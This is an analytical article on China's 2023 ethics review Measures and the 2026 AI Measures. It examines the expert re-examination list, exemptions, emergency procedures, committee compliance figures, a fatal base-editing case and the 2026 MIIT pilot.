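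3. basic research that changes the genetic material in the nucleus, or the patterns of inheritance, of human reproductive cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation;
4. clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces to treat neurological or mental illness;
5. development of systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
6. development of algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
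7. development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health.

The science ministry publishes the list and can change it as needed. The draft called it a list of "high-risk" activities, and the medical measures still use a similar name. The final text drops that label but still describes the activities as ones that may pose considerable ethical risks. The seven items changed little, although the ministry added "patterns of inheritance" to the third.

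Item 6 is difficult to apply because the Measures do not define it. The Chinese text covers systems that can mobilise opinion "and" (和) guide social consciousness, but CSET's translation has "or". On a strict reading of the Chinese, a system that can do only one of these is not on the list. In practice the two are hard to separate, and a recommendation system for news and commentary probably does both.

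China's internet regulator uses a similar phrase, "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", to decide which services need a security assessment. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a law firm's guide to algorithm filing, Wang and Yang note that the regulator's definition includes forums, short video and livestreaming. They advise companies to assume that it could cover almost any service that provides information to the public. If ethics committees adopted this reading, which the Measures do not direct them to do, many ordinary apps would need expert re-examination.

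The company first needs a favourable preliminary opinion from its own committee. It then applies to the competent authority, enclosing that opinion and the original application. The authority convenes a panel of leading scientists from the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Under the Chinese text of Article 28, the panel needs at least five members in total, although CSET's translation seems to require five scientific peers plus the other experts. Members of the company's ethics committee cannot take part.

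The panel mainly checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and ethical requirements, and whether it assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. Under Article 29, a reasonable opinion should also take account of conditions in China and the needs of technological development. The panel can therefore criticise a committee for being too cautious as well as for being careless.

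The panel agrees or disagrees by a two-thirds majority of all its experts. A panel of five therefore needs four votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel cannot formally approve a project subject to changes. Zhou and colleagues propose allowing conditional approval, and site visits where necessary. The authority should normally send the result within 30 days of receiving the application, so the two reviews can take about 60 days even without delays. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

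If the project goes ahead, the company must register it, and the committee normally conducts follow-up reviews at least every six months. A major change in risk requires a new ethics review and another expert re-examination. Article 22 does not exclude listed projects from simplified follow-up, so two members might carry out a six-monthly check if the system has had no major adjustment.

### Exemptions and undeclared projects

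Article 34 lets an organisation skip expert re-examination if the state already controls the activity through administrative approval or similar measures that include ethics as a condition. The organisation's own committee must still review the project. Han Kun expects the exemption to cover clinical trials and some work with human genetic resources, but says its exact scope is still to be settled in practice.

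The company would have a weaker case for the exemption under the 2023 text. Its recommendation algorithm must go through filing and a security assessment, according to Han Kun's 2026 overview, but filing is not the same as approval. The company would have to argue that filing is a similar measure and includes an ethics requirement. The AI Measures later added registration and filing to the exemption.

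Zhou and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that it is unrealistic for the authorities to depend on organisations to declare listed projects. They point out that ethics bodies in the European Union, Britain and the United States review high-risk research directly and that the results can influence funding. Funding bodies see projects when researchers apply for money, but a company that funds its own algorithm may never present it to anyone.

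Re-examination takes another month and brings more frequent checks, so the company has reasons not to declare its system. It could also decide in good faith that the system falls outside item 6. Article 47 makes it a violation to start a listed project without re-examination, but an authority would first have to discover the project and show that item 6's vague wording covers it.

Zhou and colleagues also fear that panels will apply uneven standards because the procedure is new. One panel might approve a risky system that another would stop. They also consider it weak protection to have experts declare their own conflicts of interest and promise confidentiality when a project could be very profitable, and they recommend stricter rules for the experts.

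### Emergencies

Every committee must prepare a procedure for urgent reviews and train people to use it. Article 35 refers to public emergencies (突发公共事件), which include epidemics and natural disasters but not a company's rush to launch a product before a competitor. CSET translates the term as "sudden public security incidents", which is narrower.

Suppose an epidemic breaks out and the company wants to redesign its recommendation system to spread health advice and limit rumours. The committee can fast-track the proposal and should normally finish within 72 hours. Under Article 36, this period includes any expert re-examination, a point the draft did not specify. Within those three days, the committee would have to form its opinion, the authority convene a panel, and the committee make the final decision. The Measures do not divide the time between the committee and the authority, although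 the AI Measures now do.

Members with relevant expertise must take part in an urgent review. If the committee has no such members, it must invite outside experts to advise it. For the epidemic proposal, it might need specialists in public health and recommendation algorithms. The committee must also monitor the project more closely after approval and give the researchers prompt advice.

Article 39 prohibits anyone from using an emergency to avoid review or lower its standards. The committee would still have to apply the full test for data and algorithms, including its protections for users. If the company could not show within 72 hours that the redesigned system was safe, the committee could demand changes or refuse approval. The committee could also take longer, because the time limit applies "generally" (一般) and the Measures do not treat a missed deadline as approval.

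## The Measures in practice and the AI rules of 2026

### Registration without public figures

In November 2023, a month before the Measures took effect, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China prepared a user manual for the registration platform, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023). The manual has separate procedures for registering an ethics committee and for registering a project on the re-examination list, and a chapter for the authorities that supervise them.

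Officials can count the registered committees and listed projects, but neither total appears to be public. No authority appears to have announced a penalty against anyone for breaking the Measures. The lack of announced penalties doesn't show that organisations comply, since an authority could order a correction without making it public.

Local authorities have added their own rules. Chongqing's guidelines of December 2024 also require review of activities that involve managing, developing, supplying or using AI, whereas the Measures cover research and development. On a literal reading, a Chongqing company that adapts a purchased AI system for its own use may need a review that a company elsewhere could avoid.

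### Committees that are too small

In the 2024 survey by Xia and colleagues, which provides the best figures on compliance, only 17 of 89 companies had an ethics committee. Most of those committees had fewer than the seven members the Measures require.

| Type of organisation | Committees | Committees with fewer than seven members | Share of all surveyed organisations with a committee of at least seven |
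|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Universities | 86 | 10 | 77% |
| Research institutes | 56 | 9 | 65% |
| Companies | 17 | 13 | 4% |

Only four companies had a committee of the required size. Some of the others may not have needed one, or may have used an outside committee. But they all worked in fields such as medicine, life science or AI, so many probably had projects that needed review.

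The companies described their risk management more favourably. Sixty-seven of the 89 reported a mechanism for monitoring ethical risks, which could be as simple as a periodic self-check. More than 30% had never held ethics training. In all four types of organisation, training consisted mainly of lectures and circulated documents, with no practice in reviewing a case.

The survey's sample was biomedical, so it is of little use for understanding AI companies. Zhou and colleagues wrote that most AI companies had no committee, but gave no count. A few large ones formed committees before the Measures, such as SenseTime in 2020 and Alibaba in 2022.

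A committee may have enough members but lack the expertise to review a project. In Zhang's *AI与伦理* (2026), Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University says that committees vary widely in ability and that members cannot know every new field, such as brain-computer interfaces or stem cells. Liu wants each committee to include specialists in the field under review, or at least to hire independent advisers.

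### A child's death after an approved treatment

A medical case shows how much the timing of a review can matter. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after experimental base editing, a technique that rewrites single letters of DNA, at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. *Science* and Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in research, reported the death in 2026. In a commentary for China Science Daily, *前沿生命医学探索必须有伦理刹车* (Qi, 2026), the sequence is as follows:

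- On 2 January 2025 the hospital's medical ethics committee approved the clinical study.
- On 17 February a toxicology report found moderate to severe liver damage in all four macaques that had received a similar treatment. One also had kidney damage.
- On 24 March the girl received the treatment by injection into her spinal fluid. She died of severe complications about a week later.

The committee approved the study before the toxicology report was complete. Qi asks whether the committee had any way to follow the study afterwards, and whether the researchers requested another review once they had the results. Qi also doubts that a hospital's own committee can easily restrain a leading scientist.

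Qi applies the medical measures and a set of 2024 rules on clinical research that investigators start themselves. The general Measures would probably not have added a second review, because their re-examination list covers changes to the genes of reproductive cells, fertilised eggs and early embryos, and this treatment targeted a living child's brain. Article 20 of the Measures does require project leaders to report changes that may alter the risks, and the macaque results would surely count. But it relies on the researchers to make the report, and in this case they had a strong interest in going ahead.

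Since 1 May 2026, a separate regulation has governed clinical research on new biomedical technologies. It requires these technologies to have a scientific basis and prohibits uses that harm health or violate ethical principles.

### From the 2025 draft to the AI Measures

China made separate rules for AI in two steps, beginning with a draft that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released for comment in August 2025. CSET translated its title as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party office that operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China, helped write the draft but had not signed the 2023 Measures.

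MIIT and nine other government departments adopted the final text of *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* ("the AI Measures") on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. Han Kun's commentary on human-like AI gives the publication date as 2 April, while Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a newsletter article with an English translation, gives 3 April. Article 37 puts the rules into force on the day of issue, so they formally bound companies for about two weeks before the public could read them.

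The AI Measures supplement the 2023 Measures, which still apply to anything the new rules don't cover. For example, the AI Measures set no voting threshold, so an AI ethics committee presumably still needs the support of two-thirds of the members present. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), calls the AI Measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework.

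| Subject | The Measures | The AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise on the committee | The relevant science or technology, ethics, law | AI technology, AI applications, ethics, law |
| Outside review | Another ethics committee | A service centre |
| Appeal by the applicant | No deadline | Within three working days |
| New decision, if the appeal has sufficient grounds | No deadline | Within seven working days |
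| Emergency review of a listed project | 72 hours in total | 36 of the 72 hours for the stage before re-examination |
| Re-examination list | Seven items | Three AI items |
| Ministry in charge | Science ministry | MIIT for AI; science ministry still guides supervision nationwide |

The appeal deadlines speed up disputes, but three working days is very little time to gather evidence about a complex model. Appeals still go to the body that made the decision. In an emergency, the expert re-examination and the committee's final decision must both be completed within 36 hours.

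The decisions a committee can make have also changed slightly. Article 16 lists approval, a second review after changes (修改后再审), and refusal. The Chinese wording of the second option means that the revised project must come back to the committee. The Geopolitechs translation calls it "approval after modification", which would let a project go ahead once the team had made the changes. The list is open-ended, so a committee may still be able to approve a project on condition that the team changes it.

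The scope of review is less clear. Under the 2023 Measures, any project that uses personal data needs review. The AI Measures apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks, and they add human dignity to the interests at stake. A harmless model trained on customer records probably still needs review because the AI Measures do not repeal the older rule, although a company could argue that it no longer does.

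Article 32 gives authorities a longer list of laws to use against violators. It names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law alongside the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The longer list matters most for companies with no grants to lose, although a company that skips an ethics review has not necessarily mishandled any data.

### Six criteria and two sets of guidelines

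Article 15 replaces the general test for data and algorithms with six criteria, each of which comes with questions for the committee:

- **Human well-being:** Does the project have scientific or social value, and do its benefits justify its risks?
- **Fairness:** Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable? Do its developers take steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨)?
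- **Controllability:** Can the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference? Can users control it and intervene?
- **Transparency:** Do the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and use technical means to make it easier to explain?
- **Traceability:** Do logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage?
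- **Privacy:** Do the developers protect private data well enough at every stage, including in research on new data technology?

These questions are much easier to use than the bare principles of 2023. A committee can ask to see the logs or watch a user try to override the system, but it must still decide how much bias or how little transparency is acceptable. In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about research ethics in general, saying that ethical principles are hard to put into practice because they lack concrete yardsticks (*凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

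Subcommittees of the national ethics commission have begun to fill this gap for particular technologies. Guidelines on AI research in medical imaging, published on 27 August 2026, include key points for ethics review. Under the guidelines, researchers should repeat their tests on different devices, in different hospitals and on different groups of patients, according to Science and Technology Daily's *从原则倡导到精细指导* (2026). An algorithm that reads scans well in one hospital may do badly in another, and a committee can check whether the research plan includes these repeated tests.

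The science ministry published guidelines on intelligent robots on 30 November. CCTV News' *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reports that people must be able to pause or stop a robot, and that a robot must not hide that it is a machine. Developers of companion robots may not optimise them for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This last rule is unusually specific because a committee can ask what the developers trained the system to maximise.

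### Whether every AI developer needs a committee

Geopolitechs states that all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI must set up an ethics committee. The wording of Article 9 partly supports this reading. It makes every organisation that carries out AI research and development responsible for managing ethics review, then provides that they "shall" establish an AI ethics committee.

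But the same sentence says they must do so in accordance with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which requires a committee only if the research touches sensitive areas. This reference would have little purpose if Article 9 covered every developer, because Article 9 has its own provisions on staff, premises and funding. Article 12 also explains what an organisation without a committee must do to have a project reviewed. The narrower reading, that an AI company needs its own committee only if its research involves a sensitive area, is therefore more convincing.

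The drafting history supports the same reading, though less strongly. The 2025 draft asked organisations "with the means" to form a committee, and CSET's summary describes a duty to set up or outsource one. The final text drops that condition and returns to the 2023 test. A small start-up with sensitive research therefore has to form a committee, even though a wealthy company with none may not have to.

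Han Kun advises that large companies must set up a committee with full-time reviewers, and that small and medium-sized companies without the capacity can use a service centre. This is sensible business advice, but Article 9 sets no size threshold and requires only "necessary" staff. The AI Measures also leave "sensitive areas" undefined, so the main uncertainty of the 2023 rules remains for AI companies.

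### Service centres

A service centre is an outside body that reviews AI projects for other organisations. Under Article 11, local authorities and national ministries can set one up at an existing institution. A centre can also offer training and advice, and carry out expert re-examinations for the authorities. Organisations without a capable committee and researchers without an employer take their projects to a centre.

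This gives small companies a clearer route than the 2023 Measures, under which they had to find another organisation's committee with no guidance on where to look. Centres must also have full-time staff who can review AI projects, a requirement that does not apply to ordinary committees. A centre that sees dozens of similar systems could become much better at spotting problems than a company committee that meets twice a year.

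The rules on how centres decide are looser. Under Articles 14 and 20, a centre "may refer to" the rules for committees when it organises a review, so it is unclear whether a centre needs seven members, people from outside the institution or a quorum of five.

A centre cannot both review and re-examine the same project, since it would be checking its own work. No similar rule stops it from advising a company on a project's design and then reviewing the project. The AI Measures also set no rules on fees, so a centre may have the same reason as any outside committee to keep its clients happy.

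### What remains for expert re-examination

The three AI items on the new list match the last three on the 2023 list. Han Kun suggests that a companion robot could count as a human-machine system, a large-scale virtual presenter as a public-opinion system, and some industrial robots as autonomous decision-making systems.

Article 26 may exempt many of these projects from re-examination. It applies if the state already controls an activity through registration, filing or approval, and if ethics is a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. It lists deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI as examples. The organisation's committee or a service centre must still review each project.

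Public-opinion systems are the most likely to qualify for exemption from re-examination, because the algorithm-filing rules describe the services they cover in similar words. A company that offers a news feed or a chatbot to the Chinese public will therefore usually have to file its algorithm. Many of these companies must also have a system for ethics review, so they can argue that the regulator already supervises ethics. If authorities accept this argument, most public-opinion systems that reach Chinese users will avoid re-examination.

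That would leave mainly systems outside the filing rules, such as a university prototype that never reaches the public or a product sold only abroad. There is no official figure for how many such systems exist. The list would still matter for the other systems, because Article 26 waives only the re-examination. Their organisations must still register them and carry out the more frequent follow-up reviews.

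The result also depends on timing. A company typically files an algorithm around the launch of a service, but re-examination is supposed to come before the research begins. Han Kun illustrates the exemption with a company that has already completed its security assessment and filing. If the exemption requires a completed filing, a new system would still need re-examination during its development. Article 26 does not expressly require one, however, and companies will probably argue that a future filing is enough.

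Han Kun also describes the exemption more narrowly than Article 26 does. It describes the exemption as covering cases in which ethics is a condition of approval, but the article also accepts ethics as "regulatory content" (监管内容), which is a much easier test to meet. The article does not specify who decides whether a project qualifies, so a company could decide for itself and find out only later that the authority disagrees.

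The exemption is less likely to apply to the other two items, because the rules on algorithm filing were not written for factory robots or brain implants. Companion AI may be an exception. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 require a security assessment when a provider launches a human-like companion service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Han Kun expects such a service to be exempt from re-examination if its filing already covers ethics.

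The AI Measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says companies must do so. Zhong Lun's remark about the value of a committee in algorithm registration suggests that regulators may ask for proof in practice, but they would need to rely on the filing rules to do so.

### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot programme to test the new system. It began in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each province could nominate one or two cities and had until 20 May to submit a plan. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November.

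SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards, sets out what the ministry wanted from it:

- ethics committees in organisations, and service centres for those without one;
- at least three expert re-examinations, whose lessons would help update the list;
- more than five technical standards, on subjects such as risk assessment and how to set up a committee;
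- a database of cases involving ethical risks;
- trials of certification for AI ethics management systems.

The target of three re-examinations in six months is low for provinces with large AI industries. Officials may have wanted a few careful trials of a new procedure. They may also have expected few projects to need re-examination, which would fit a broad reading of Article 26.

The ministry monitored progress every month and promised successful regions publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards encourage cities to take part but also give them a reason to report success. A count of completed reviews would be little guide to their quality unless cities also published how many projects their committees changed or refused.

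Chengdu Shangbao's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) reports that MIIT described the work in several cities as under way at a press conference on 26 August. The cities were due to send the ministry summary reports at the end of the pilot, but five days after it closed, no results appeared to be public.
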